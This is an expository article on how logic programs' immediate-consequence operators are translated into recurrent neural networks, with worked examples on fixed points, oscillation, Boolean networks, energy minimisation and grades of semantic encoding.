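# Logic programs as neural network dynamics: how consequence operators are mapped onto networks, and what the mappings preserve

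## Logic programs, consequence operators and networks as repeated maps

A logic program is a finite set of rules of the form "head if body", meaning that the head holds whenever the body does. The programmer writes the rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Prolog is the best-known logic programming language. An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and it usually acquires its behaviour through training rather than from written rules.

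Both can nevertheless be described as maps. A logic program defines a map that takes a set of facts to the facts that follow from it in one step. A network whose outputs feed back into its inputs defines a map from one pattern of activity to the next. Since the 1990s researchers have built networks whose map reproduces or approximates the map of a given program. They hope to combine the robustness and learning abilities of networks with the explicit knowledge and reasoning of logic, as Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007) explain in *Connectionist Model Generation*.

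### Rules, atoms and interpretations

Bader and colleagues illustrate their method on a program of three rules that defines the even and the odd numbers:

e(0).
e(s(X)) ← o(X).
o(X) ← ¬e(X).

The arrow means "if" and ¬ means "not". The constant 0 is zero and s means "plus one", so s(s(0)) is the number two, and sⁿ(0) abbreviates n applications of s. In words, zero is even, the number after an odd number is even, and a number is odd if it is not even. A rule with an empty body, like e(0), is called a fact.

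Expressions such as e(s(X)) and o(X) are atoms. An atom without variables is a ground atom, such as e(s(0)), which means "one is even" and is either true or false. Replacing X by 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on turns a rule with a variable, such as e(s(X)) ← o(X), into infinitely many ground instances, such as e(s(0)) ← o(0) and e(s(s(0))) ← o(s(0)). In the textbook *Mathematical Aspects of Logic Programming Semantics*, Hitzler and Seda remark that these variable-free rules are often easier to study than the program itself.

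An interpretation is a set of ground atoms. Atoms in the set are true and all others are false. Any set of ground atoms is an interpretation, including the empty set, the set of all ground atoms, and {e(0), o(0)}, which makes 0 both even and odd. The body of a ground rule is true in an interpretation if the interpretation contains all of the body's plain atoms and none of its negated atoms. A program is definite if none of its rule bodies contains negation. Normal programs allow negation in rule bodies. The even/odd program is normal but not definite because one of its rule bodies contains ¬e(X).

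### One step of inference

The immediate-consequence operator of a program P, written T_P, maps an interpretation I to the heads of all ground rules whose bodies I makes true:

T_P(I) = { A : P has a ground instance A ← L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ with every Lᵢ true in I }

Each Lᵢ is an atom or a negated atom. The operator goes back to Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski, who used it in 1976 to study programs without negation. Fitting (2000), in *Fixpoint Semantics for Logic Programming*, describes it as a "revision operator" that takes a set of beliefs and returns the beliefs that one pass through the rules supports. An atom of I stays in T_P(I) only if some rule derives it from I. Facts are always in T_P(I), because an empty body is true in every interpretation.

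Start the even/odd program from the empty set, and write e(1) for e(s(0)) and so on. In the empty set no number is even, so the rule o(X) ← ¬e(X) makes every number odd. No number is odd either, so only the fact puts anything among the even numbers:

T_P(∅) = {e(0), o(0), o(1), o(2), …}

Applying the operator to that result makes every successor even, because every number was odd. It also makes every number except zero odd, because only zero was even. This second step gives {e(0), e(1), e(2), …, o(1), o(2), …}. The third step removes e(1), because o(0) is gone, and all the odd atoms, because every number was even. This leaves {e(0), e(2), e(3), …}. The fourth step gives {e(0), o(1)}.

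| Step | e(0) | o(0) | e(1) | o(1) | e(2) | o(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | true | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | false | false | true | false | false |
| 5 | true | false | false | true | true | true |
| 6 | true | false | false | true | true | false |

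The sets vary between infinite and very small, but at each step one more column becomes permanently correct: e(0) from step 1, o(0) from step 2, e(1) from step 3, and so on.

### Models and supported models

A model of a program is an interpretation in which every ground rule with a true body also has a true head. T_P(I) is the set of heads of all ground rules whose bodies are true in I, so I is a model exactly when T_P(I) ⊆ I.

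That is a weak requirement. The set of all ground atoms is a model of every program, since no head is false in it, and for the even/odd program it makes each number both even and odd. A model can therefore contain atoms that no rule justifies. An interpretation I is supported if every atom in it is the head of some ground rule whose body is true in I, which is the opposite inclusion, I ⊆ T_P(I). Apt, Blair and Walker (1988), in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, prove a lemma for each inclusion. Together, the lemmas imply that the supported models of a program are the fixed points of T_P, the interpretations with T_P(I) = I.

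The intended model of the even/odd program, in which e is true of 0, 2, 4, … and o is true of 1, 3, 5, …, is a fixed point of T_P, because the even numbers are zero and the successors of the odd numbers, and the odd numbers are the numbers that are not even. The set of all ground atoms is not a fixed point, because e is true of every number in it, so T_P derives no o-atoms and maps it to the set of all e-atoms.

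Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda point out in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks* that the fixed points are exactly the models of the program's Clark completion. The completion is formed by merging the rules that share a head and then reading each "if" as "if and only if", which is often what programmers mean. In the completion of the even/odd program, a number is even exactly when it is zero or the successor of an odd number, and odd exactly when it is not even.

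Support can be circular, however. Strass (2025), in the lecture *Negation*, gives the program p ← q, q ← p, which has two supported models, the empty set and {p, q}. In the second, p and q support only each other. Stable models are the supported models in which no atom is supported only circularly.

### Definite programs have a least model

Van Emden and Kowalski proved in 1976 that the least model of a definite program P can be built by applying T_P repeatedly, starting from the empty set. Each interpretation in the resulting sequence contains the previous one, and their union is the least model, which is contained in every other model of P. It is also the least fixed point of T_P.

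Fitting uses a version of the even/odd program that does without negation:

even(0).
even(s(X)) ← odd(X).
odd(s(X)) ← even(X).

Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {even(0)}, then {even(0), odd(1)}, then {even(0), odd(1), even(2)}, adding one atom per step. Every atom in the full set appears after finitely many steps, but no finite number of steps produces the whole set.

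The proof uses the monotonicity of T_P. Without negation, adding atoms to I never makes a true body false, so I ⊆ K implies T_P(I) ⊆ T_P(K). Since ∅ ⊆ T_P(∅), applying T_P repeatedly to both sides shows that each stage contains the one before. The union of the stages is a fixed point because every body is finite. If all the atoms of a body lie in the union, they all lie in some single stage, and the next stage contains the head. The union is least because every model M contains the empty set, and if M contains a stage S, it also contains the next, since T_P(S) ⊆ T_P(M) ⊆ M.

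A definite program can have fixed points other than the least one. Fitting adds the rule even(X) ← even(X), which is a tautology. The least fixed point does not change, but in the largest one every number is now even, and every number except zero is odd.

### What negation takes away

If rule bodies can contain negation, the consequence operator may no longer be monotone, and the theorem no longer holds. The smallest example that Apt and colleagues give is the single rule A ← ¬B. Its operator maps the empty set to {A} but maps the larger set {B} to the empty set. Both {A} and {B} are models, but their intersection, the empty set, is not, so the program has no least model. It still has a single supported model, {A}, because {A} is the operator's only fixed point.

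For the program p ← ¬p, T_P has no fixed point. It maps the empty set to {p} and {p} to the empty set, so repeated application alternates between these two interpretations, which are the only ones. The program does have a model, {p}, but no rule supports p in that model.

One such rule can leave an otherwise sensible program without a supported model. Strass's example combines the fact "infection" with the rule ill ← ¬ill ∧ infection. The program's completion is contradictory, so everything follows from it, including that the patient is healthy.

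A program may also have fixed points that repeated application of T_P misses. The program p ← ¬q, q ← ¬p has two supported models, {p} and {q}, but starting from the empty set, T_P alternates forever between {p, q} and the empty set. A method that finds a program's meaning by iterating T_P therefore has to handle this case as well as p ← ¬p.

### Levels and acyclic programs

The even/odd program behaves well despite containing negation, and a numbering of its atoms explains why. A level mapping assigns a positive whole number |A|, the level of A, to every ground atom A. A negated atom has the same level as the atom. A program is acyclic if some level mapping gives the head of every ground rule a higher level than each atom in that rule's body. Hitzler and colleagues trace level mappings to the study of when Prolog programs terminate.

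For the even/odd program Bader and colleagues choose

|e(sⁿ(0))| = 2n + 1 and |o(sⁿ(0))| = 2n + 2,

which orders the atoms as e(0), o(0), e(1), o(1), and so on. The rule for odd numbers has a head of level 2n + 2 and a body atom of level 2n + 1. The rule for even numbers has a head e(sⁿ⁺¹(0)) of level 2n + 3 and a body atom o(sⁿ(0)) of level 2n + 2. Both go downhill from head to body, as they must. The mapping is also injective: no two atoms share a number.

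These levels are the columns of the table above and explain its pattern. Any rule for an atom of level 1 has an empty body, so the atom's value is final after one step. An atom of level 2 can depend only on atoms of level 1, so its value is final after two steps. By induction, every atom of level k has its final value by step k.

The troublesome programs all fail the test. The rule p ← ¬p would need |p| > |p|, and so would p ← p; the pair p ← ¬q, q ← ¬p would need |p| > |q| and |q| > |p|. But the name "acyclic" undersells the condition, because a program can violate it without containing any loop. Take a definite program that Fitting discusses for a related purpose:

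p(s(X)) ← p(X).
q(0) ← p(X).

The levels of p(0), p(s(0)), p(s(s(0))), … must keep increasing, and q(0) needs a level above them all, so no whole number can be its level. Without whole-number levels for every atom, the iteration need not converge to the program's only fixed point, in which every atom is false. If it starts with every atom true, each step makes one more p-atom false and leaves infinitely many true, so q(0) remains true at every finite step.

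### Networks as maps on states

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, were already treating all-or-none neurons as propositions and nets of them, with or without circular paths, as logical expressions. In current notation a network with n units has a state x, a vector of n numbers, and updates it by

x(t+1) = g(W x(t) + b).

The entry w_kj of the matrix W is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit k, b is the vector of constant biases, and the activation function g acts on each coordinate separately. All units update at once. Hitzler and colleagues write the same update with a threshold θ_k in place of the bias. They define a unit's potential as the weighted sum of its inputs minus θ_k, so b_k = −θ_k.

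The function g determines the type of unit. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its potential is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. These values can be read directly as true and false, which makes proofs easy. A sigmoid unit replaces the jump with a gradual rise, for instance σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which approaches 0 for very negative z and 1 for very positive z. Standard back-propagation needs this slope to adjust the weights. A linear unit outputs its weighted sum.

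In a feed-forward network the units form layers, and each unit sends its output only to the next layer. With an input layer, one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a single linear output unit, the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ − θⱼ),

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j and cⱼ the weight from there to the output. Such a network computes its function once and stops. To get a recurrent network, give it as many output units as input units and connect each output back to the corresponding input with weight 1. Hitzler and colleagues call the feed-forward part the kernel, and Bader and colleagues call it the core. In the three-layer case a signal takes two updates to cross the core and one more to return to the input, and each round trip applies f once more: f(x), f(f(x)), and so on.

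A fixed point of a recurrent network is a state that the update leaves unchanged, and a network that settles reaches or approaches one. Hitzler and colleagues build their approach on the parallel between these states and the fixed points of T_P. One or more fixed points of T_P give a program its meaning, and people often find them by iterating T_P. A recurrent network iterates the function its core computes, so if the core computes T_P, a fixed point of the network is a supported model of the program.

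Networks can also reproduce programs whose consequence operator has no fixed point or more than one. A single threshold unit with bias ½ and a self-connection of weight −1 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, as the operator of p ← ¬p does. With bias −½ and a self-connection of weight +1, the unit keeps whatever value it starts with, so it has the two fixed points of p ← p. Replacing the self-inhibiting threshold unit with a sigmoid one gives x(t+1) = σ(β(½ − x(t))), where a larger β means a steeper curve. This unit always has a fixed point at x = ½. If β is below 4, the state converges to it from any start. If β is above 4, a state that starts anywhere else approaches an oscillation between a low and a high value. The smooth network for p ← ¬p can therefore settle at ½, which is neither true nor false, even though the program has no supported model.

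## Exact networks for programs with finitely many atoms

When a program has finitely many ground atoms, a network can give each atom its own unit and represent an interpretation as a pattern of ones and zeros. Any program without variables qualifies, as does any Datalog program, which may contain variables but no function symbols such as s. A Datalog program has finitely many constants and therefore finitely many ground atoms, so replacing each rule by its ground instances gives a finite program without variables.

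In 1994, Hölldobler and Kalinke published a translation from programs with finitely many atoms to networks that compute T_P exactly. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that threshold units can act as logical connectives. Bader and Hitzler explain in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* that the new idea was to build a network for the program's consequence operator instead of for the program itself. Hitzler and colleagues later revised and extended the construction.

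### The translation

Take a program with m atoms and n ground rules, and put the atoms in some fixed order. An interpretation then becomes a vector of m numbers, with a 1 for every true atom and a 0 for every false one. The network has three layers:

1. The input layer and the output layer have m threshold units each. Unit i of either layer stands for the i-th atom and has threshold 0.5.
2. The hidden layer has one threshold unit per rule. A connection of weight 1 leads from it to the output unit of the rule's head.
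3. Each atom in the rule's body has a connection from its input unit to the rule's hidden unit. The weight is 1 for a plain atom and −1 for a negated one.
4. The hidden unit has threshold l − 0.5, where l is the number of plain atoms in the body.

Suppose rule r has the plain atoms B₁, …, B_l and the negated atoms C₁, …, C_k in its body. If x is the input vector, the hidden unit of r and the output unit of an atom A take the values

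h_r = 1 if x(B₁) + … + x(B_l) − x(C₁) − … − x(C_k) ≥ l − ½, and 0 otherwise,
y_A = 1 if Σ h_r ≥ ½, summing over the rules r with head A, and 0 otherwise.

The weighted sum in the formula for h_r is at most l. It equals l exactly when every plain atom in the body is true and every negated one is false, that is, when the body is true. Because the sum is a whole number, it is otherwise at most l − 1, which is below the threshold. The hidden unit therefore computes the "and" of the body. The output unit computes an "or" over the rules with head A, so y_A = 1 exactly when at least one of those rules has a true body, which is the definition of T_P.

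The translation also handles special cases correctly. The hidden unit of a fact has no inputs and threshold −0.5, so it is always active. The output unit of an atom that heads no rule has no inputs and threshold 0.5, so it is never active. In a contradictory body such as B ∧ ¬B, the two contributions cancel, and the sum of 0 stays below the threshold of 0.5. The exception is a repeated literal, which must be deleted first. Otherwise the body B ∧ B would get threshold 1.5 but a single connection of weight 1, and its hidden unit could never become active.

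Any threshold above l − 1 and up to l would give the same results. Setting it to l − 1/2 leaves a margin of one half on both sides, which is useful when sigmoid units replace the threshold units to make the network trainable.

### A worked example

Hitzler and colleagues apply the translation to the program

A.
C ← A ∧ ¬B.
C ← ¬A ∧ B.

It has three atoms and three rules, so the network has three units in each layer. The hidden units have these weights and thresholds:

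| Rule | Weight from A | Weight from B | Weight from C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C ← A ∧ ¬B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C ← ¬A ∧ B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The iteration starts with every atom false, and each output becomes the next input. The vectors list the atoms in the order A, B, C and the hidden units in the order of the rules.

| Round | Input | Weighted sums | Hidden units | Output |
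|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

The network maps the state (1, 0, 1) to itself. This state stands for {A, C}, the program's only supported model. The other seven starting states all lead to it. After one round A is true and B is false, whatever they were before, and C is true by the end of the second round. The program is acyclic, with A and B on level 1 and C on level 2, so two rounds are always enough.

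### Why the network needs a hidden layer

The input units can sometimes feed the output units directly. An atom that heads only one rule needs no hidden unit, because its output unit can use the weights and threshold of that rule's hidden unit. An atom that heads several rules needs none either if each rule has a single atom in its body, since one unit can compute an "or" as well as an "and". But one unit cannot always compute an "or" of several "and"s, so other atoms may need hidden units.

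The two rules for C in the example make C true when exactly one of A and B is true. This is exclusive or, the textbook example of a function that a single threshold unit cannot compute. With weights a and b and threshold θ, the unit would need a ≥ θ, b ≥ θ, 0 < θ and a + b < θ. Since θ is positive, the first two inequalities give a + b ≥ 2θ > θ, which contradicts the last.

Those rules contain negation, so they do not exclude the possibility that definite programs could manage without a hidden layer. Hitzler and colleagues exclude it with the program

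A ← B.
A ← C ∧ D.
A ← E ∧ F.

Suppose that a single threshold unit computed A from the six atoms, with a weight for each atom and a threshold θ. In the program, C and D are interchangeable, as are E and F, and so are the pairs C, D and E, F. Exchanging the weights in any of these ways therefore gives another set that works with the same θ. The average of several working sets also works, because if every set gives a sum of at least θ, so does their average, and the same holds for sums below θ. Averaging over all the exchanges gives C, D, E and F one common weight u. When only C and D are true, A should be true, so 2u ≥ θ. When only C and E are true, A should be false, so 2u < θ. These inequalities contradict each other, so no single threshold unit can compute A.

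The published proof also averages in the weight of B, which the program does not justify because B alone makes A true but C alone does not. The result holds without that step, and even without the rule A ← B, since the other two rules already make a hidden layer necessary. A network with one hidden layer can represent the program using three hidden units with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and weight 1 on all connections.

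### Size and speed

The network has 2m + n units. It has one connection from the input layer for every literal (an atom or a negated atom) in a rule body and one connection to the output layer for every rule, so it has at most about m × n connections. The network is therefore at most a constant factor larger than the program. The last example needs 15 units and 8 connections. A fact needs no hidden unit if its output unit has threshold −0.5.

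For a Datalog program, however, the relevant size is that of the ground program, which can be far larger than the program as written. For example, the rule path(X,Z) ← edge(X,Y) ∧ path(Y,Z) extends a path by one edge. With 100 constants there are 20,000 ground atoms, and this one rule has a million ground instances, each with its own hidden unit.

One application of T_P takes two update steps, one for the hidden layer and one for the output layer, whatever the size of the program. A sequential machine needs time proportional to m × n in the worst case. Hitzler and colleagues call the parallel computation optimal because the number of units multiplied by the number of steps grows no faster than m × n. Here, a unit's weighted sum over as many as m inputs counts as a single step.

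### Closing the loop

Once every output unit feeds back into the input unit of the same atom, a round trip takes three updates. The input units have threshold 0.5, so they pass a 0 or a 1 on unchanged. If x(t) is the pattern on the input layer at time t, then

x(t + 3) = T_P(x(t)).

The number of rounds depends on how the rules build on each other. In the program with the fact A₁ and the rules A₂ ← A₁, A₃ ← A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, each round makes one more atom true, so the network needs about 3n updates, which is no better in order of magnitude than a sequential machine. If every second atom is a fact and each remaining atom follows directly from one of them, five updates are enough for any number of atoms.

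Because all the layers update at every step, the loop carries three runs of T_P at once. The patterns x(0), x(3), x(6), … form one run, x(1), x(4), x(7), … another, and x(2), x(5), x(8), … a third. If a user sets the input layer to some interpretation and leaves the other units at 0, one run starts from that interpretation and the other two start from the empty set. This does not affect the final state if all three runs end in the same interpretation. But for the program p ← p, both {p} and the empty set are fixed points of T_P, so when the input layer starts at {p} and the other units at 0, p's input unit goes through 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … forever. To follow a single run, an observer has to read the input layer at every third update.

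*The Core Method*, by Bader, Hitzler and colleagues, cites a 1994 theorem that for every acyclic program without variables there is a recurrent network that converges from any initial input to the unique fixed point of T_P. The levels again explain this, since an atom of level k has its final value by round k, whatever the starting interpretation. A finite program with m atoms needs at most m levels, so m rounds suffice.

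Some programs with loops also settle on the same state from every starting state. In the program A ← A ∧ B, nothing derives B, so B is false after one round and A is false after two. The program is not acyclic, because A would need a higher level than itself.

Hitzler and colleagues cover such cases with a more general condition, that T_P is a contraction: for some way of measuring the distance between interpretations, it shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. A converse holds as well. If the network for a program settles on the same state from every start, then T_P is a contraction for some metric, that is, for some measure of distance. With finitely many atoms, this metric can be written down. Let k(I) be the number of rounds that T_P needs to take I to the fixed point, and for different interpretations I and J let

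d(I, J) = 2^max(k(I), k(J)).

The distance from an interpretation to itself is 0. Each application of T_P lowers the larger of the two counts by one, so it at least halves every distance. For the program A ← A ∧ B, the interpretation {A, B} is two applications from the fixed point ∅, at distance 4. The first application gives {A}, at distance 2, and the second gives ∅.

Hitzler and Seda (2001), in *A "Converse" of the Banach Contraction Mapping Theorem*, prove a general version that also covers infinite spaces, again with a factor of one half. In the finite construction, the metric comes from counting the rounds to the fixed point, so it cannot be used to find out whether a program converges.

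### Programs that oscillate or have several end states

A program with m atoms has 2^m interpretations, so every run of T_P eventually revisits one. Each interpretation has exactly one successor, so the run then repeats the same cycle forever. A fixed point is a cycle of length one. In *Oscillating Behavior of Logic Programs*, Inoue and Sakama (2012) call a non-empty set of interpretations a supported class if T_P maps the set onto itself. The cycles are the supported classes that contain no smaller supported class, and those with a single member correspond to the supported models.

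Small programs already show quite different combinations:

| Program | Fixed points | Longer cycles |
|---|---|---|
| p ← ¬p | none | ∅ and {p} |
| A ← B, B ← A | ∅ and {A, B} | {A} and {B} |
| p ← ¬q, q ← ¬p, r ← q | {p} and {q, r} | {p, q} and {r} |
| p ← q, q ← p ∧ r, r ← ¬p | {r} | {p, r} and {q} |
| p ← ¬q, q ← ¬r, r ← ¬p | none | one of length 2, one of length 6 |

For A ← B, B ← A, the network swaps the two values in every round. If the values are equal, nothing changes, and if they differ, they alternate forever. This program is definite because it contains no negation, so definiteness alone does not guarantee convergence from every start. From the empty set, however, the stages of a definite program only grow, so its network reaches the least model after at most m rounds.

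*Learning from interpretation transition* (Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama, 2013) works through the fourth program in the table. From {p, q, r}, the run goes through {p, q}, {p} and ∅ to {r}, where it stays. From {q, r}, it goes to {p, r} and then alternates between {q} and {p, r}, so it never reaches {r}, the program's only supported model. Five of the eight interpretations lead to the fixed point and three lead to the cycle.

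Inoue and colleagues treat such programs as Boolean networks, finite sets of on/off variables in which a logical function of the variables determines each one's next value. Biologists use these networks to model genes that switch each other on and off. Each atom represents a gene, and the rules with that atom as their head describe how the gene is regulated. *Inference of Dynamic Boolean Networks* (Inoue, 2013) uses the last program in the table to represent the repressilator, a gene circuit from 2000 in which three genes suppress each other in a ring. The program has no fixed point, because going once around the ring would make p the opposite of itself.

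The loops in a program's dependency graph constrain the fixed points of T_P, and they can be found without running the program. The graph has an arrow from each body atom to the head of its rule, marked negative if the atom is negated. A cycle is odd or even according to its number of negative arrows. Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬*, prove that a Datalog program with negation has a stable model if it has no odd cycles. T_P then has at least one fixed point, because every stable model is a supported model. They also prove that a program without even cycles has at most one stable model. Such a program has no cycles of purely positive arrows, since zero is even, so no atom can support itself in a circle. Its supported models are therefore exactly its stable models, and T_P has at most one fixed point.

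These results concern only whether fixed points exist. The program A ← B, B ← A has no odd cycle and has two fixed points, but a network that starts from {A} reaches neither.

Some of the oscillations also depend on updating all the units at once. Trinh and colleagues compare this with updating one variable at a time, using the third program in the table. From {r}, both p and q are due to become true, because both are false. If they change together, the state becomes {p, q}, each suppresses the other, and the cycle continues. If p changes first, q stays false and the run ends in {p}. Under one-at-a-time updates, only the two fixed points remain as end states. The exact match with T_P therefore requires all the units of a layer to update together.

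### Trajectories and program text

Let N be the function that one pass through the layers computes, and let i(x) be the interpretation that a pattern x stands for. Exactness then means that

i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x))

for each of the 2^m patterns x, an equation that *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) also uses. Applying it k times gives i(Nᵏ(x)) = T_Pᵏ(i(x)), so the network and the program agree after any number of rounds. Fixed points, cycles, the number of rounds before a run reaches them and the set of starting points that lead to each of them are all the same.

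A network can have the same fixed points as a program without computing its consequence operator. For example, the operator of A ← B, B ← A swaps {A} and {B}. A network that makes A and B both true if both were true before, and both false otherwise, has the same two fixed points, but it sends {A} and {B} to the empty set in one round and never oscillates. It computes the operator of a different program, A ← A ∧ B, B ← A ∧ B.

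The network's input-output behavior does not determine the program's text. For example, adding the rule C ← A ∧ ¬B ∧ D to a program that already has C ← A ∧ ¬B adds a hidden unit but does not change T_P. Any map on interpretations can still be turned back into some program. Inoue and colleagues give an algorithm that learns one from pairs of an interpretation and its successor. For each atom that is true in the successor, it writes a rule with that atom as its head and a body that lists every atom of the first interpretation and the negation of every other atom. It then merges rules that differ only in details that don't matter. From the eight transitions of the fourth program in the table, it recovers the original three rules. In general, the learned program always has the same transitions as the original, but its rules can differ.

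*Neural logic programs and neural nets* (Antić, 2024) constructs a program directly from a network, without observing the network's transitions. Antić describes this approach as dual to the method that starts from a program. Each threshold unit gets one rule, whose body contains the units that feed it and their weights. The rule applies when the weighted sum of its body reaches the head's threshold. The resulting program has exactly the same consequence operator as the network. Rules without weights can express the same operator, but a program sometimes needs many more of them. For example, a unit with eleven inputs of weight 1 and threshold 6 needs one weighted rule or 462 unweighted rules, one for each way of choosing six of the eleven inputs.

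## What it means for a network to encode a program

Hölldobler and Kalinke's network reproduces T_P at every step. Other networks only end up in the right states, or close to them, but researchers say that these encode logic too. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022; journal version 2025) proposes one definition to cover most such systems.

### Semantic encoding

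The definition applies to any knowledge base L, a set of sentences in some logic. It distinguishes visible units, which carry meaning, from hidden units. Each network also has a computation time, the number of updates that count as one step. N(x) is the state the network reaches from x in one step.

An encoding map i assigns a set of interpretations to every network state, and it must assign the same set to states that agree on all visible units. Usually each visible unit represents one atom, and i assigns to each state all the interpretations that agree with it on those atoms.

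Only the limit states count, those that some run keeps returning to or approaching. In a network with finitely many states, they are the fixed points and the members of cycles. If X_inf is the set of limit states, an aggregation rule Agg merges their interpretations into one set:

M_N = Agg({ i(x) : x ∈ X_inf }).

The sets of interpretations that match each state are combined by union if each state determines the truth of every relevant atom, and by intersection if each state determines only some. Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate intersection with a network of four units. Two units select one of four objects, and the other two give the truth values of two properties of that object. Each of the four stable states describes a single object, and only one interpretation agrees with all four descriptions.

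Let M_L be the set of models of L. The network is a neural model of L if M_N is not empty and M_N ⊆ M_L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, L entails every set of sentences that is true throughout M_N. Researchers usually prove this by showing that M_N = M_L. For logic programs, Odense and d'Avila Garcez count only the fixed points of T_P as models, so "model" here means supported model.

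Their introductory example is the program

A.
C ← A.
C ← B.

The network has visible threshold units for A, B and C and one hidden unit h. Units A and B have no inputs, and their biases are 1 and −1, so after the first update A is always on and B is always off. Unit h turns on if A or B was on, and C turns on if h was on. With the units in the order A, B, h, C, a run from (0, 1, 0, 1) goes to (1, 0, 1, 0) and then to (1, 0, 1, 1), where it stays. Every other start leads to the same state within three updates. That state stands for {A, C}, the program's only supported model, so the network is a semantic encoding of the program.

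The result depends on what counts as a model. If the rules are ordinary implications, {A, B, C} is also a model. Then "not B" is true in everything the network represents but does not follow from the rules, so the network is only a neural model.

Whether the network encodes the program also depends on how many updates count as one step. From the state (0, 1, 0, 1), which stands for {B, C}, one update leads to {A}, whereas T_P({B, C}) = {A, C}. If two updates count as one step, the network computes T_P exactly. After two updates, C is on if and only if A or B was on at the start, whatever the value of h.

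### Four grades of agreement

In the strictest sense, a network encodes a program if its update matches the program's consequence operator at every step, so that i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x)). The exact translation satisfies this equation. The next strictest sense requires the network and the operator to match only on fixed points. The three-atom network meets only this weaker condition when one update counts as a step.

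Neither semantic encoding nor agreement on single steps implies the other. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that agreement on single steps yields a semantic encoding if the map reaches every model and both T_P and the network always converge to a fixed point. Without convergence, it may not. The exact network for A ← B, B ← A cycles between {A} and {B}, so both are in M_N. Neither is a supported model, so the network is not even a neural model of the program whose operator it computes. The network for A ← A ∧ B, B ← A ∧ B has the same two fixed points and no cycles, so it is a semantic encoding of the first program even though its single steps differ from that program's.

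A cycle can also encode a sentence. In another example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez, two units each have bias 2, a self-connection of weight −1 and a connection of weight −1.5 from the other unit. From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under union it encodes the sentence "A and B have the same truth value", although it has no fixed point. If the network's update is read as a consequence operator, it is the operator of the program A ← ¬A, A ← ¬B, B ← ¬A, B ← ¬B, which has no supported model.

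Networks can reach the same models by a different route, namely by minimizing a quantity called energy. In a symmetric network, the connection between two units has the same weight w_jk in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. Its energy is

E(x) = −Σ w_jk x_j x_k − Σ b_j x_j,

where the first sum takes each pair of units once. Turning unit j on changes the energy by minus the unit's total input, so a threshold unit that updates alone never raises it. Pinkas, in *The equivalence of connectionist energy minimization and propositional calculus satisfiability*, says that an energy function describes a formula if its minima are exactly the formula's models, and shows that every satisfiable formula has such a function. Some formulas need products of three or more variables. Pinkas's *Symmetric Neural Nets and Propositional Logic* converts these into ordinary pairwise connections by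 adding hidden units.

To apply this to a logic program, one can use its Clark completion, whose models are the program's supported models. The completion of p ← ¬q, q ← ¬p says that exactly one of p and q is true. A suitable energy is (1 − p − q)², which equals 1 − p − q + 2pq when p and q are 0 or 1. Without the constant, which has no effect, this is the energy of two units with bias 1 and a connection of weight −2. The units always settle on {p} or {q} if they update one at a time, but if they update together, they compute T_P and can oscillate.

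A network may fail to reach the global minima of its energy, even when they are the right ones. Take the program that consists of the two facts A and B, and the energy 1 + A + B − 3AB. The energy is 1 for the empty set, 2 for {A} and for {B}, and 0 for {A, B}, so its only global minimum is the program's model. In the corresponding network, each unit has bias −1 and a connection of weight 3 from the other. If both units start off, each receives an input of −1 and stays off, so the network remains at the empty set, which is a local minimum. The energy 2 − A − B has the same global minimum and no other local minimum. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore call a symmetric network a semantic encoding only if it always reaches a global minimum. They mention simulated annealing, a search with random moves that gradually become rarer, as a way to guarantee this.

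*Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) extends the approach to contradictory knowledge. In Pinkas's penalty logic, every sentence has a penalty, and the models are the interpretations whose violated sentences have the lowest total penalty. The sentences "A or B" with penalty 3 and "not B" with penalty 2 give the energy 3(1 − A)(1 − B) + 2B, which is 0 only for {A}. Adding "not A" with penalty 1 makes the three sentences contradictory, but {A} still has the lowest total penalty.

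Approximate agreement is the loosest grade. Odense and d'Avila Garcez define a fidelity measure as a number between 0 and 1 that equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model. One such measure is the long-run probability that the network is in a state that represents a model. In their example, a random input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the knowledge base requires exactly one of two outputs to be on. If the input is 1, the outputs turn on independently with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and the requirement holds with probability 0.46. If the input is 0, the probabilities are 1 and 0.2, and the requirement holds with probability 0.8. The fidelity is the average, 0.63. The preprint gives 0.37, which is the probability that the requirement fails.

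A network can closely approximate a program's consequence operator at each step without preserving its fixed points. The operator of the program p ← p maps each of its two interpretations, ∅ and {p}, to itself. A linear unit with a self-connection of weight 0.99 approximates this operator with an error of at most 0.01 per step, but if it starts at 1, its activation falls below ½ after 69 steps and then approaches 0, so the fixed point {p} is lost.

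### Programs that T_P cannot tell apart

Hitzler notes in *Corollaries on the fixpoint completion* that the consequence operator T_P represents a program only up to subsumption equivalence, a term from Michael Maher's 1988 work. Two programs are subsumption-equivalent if they have the same consequence operator.

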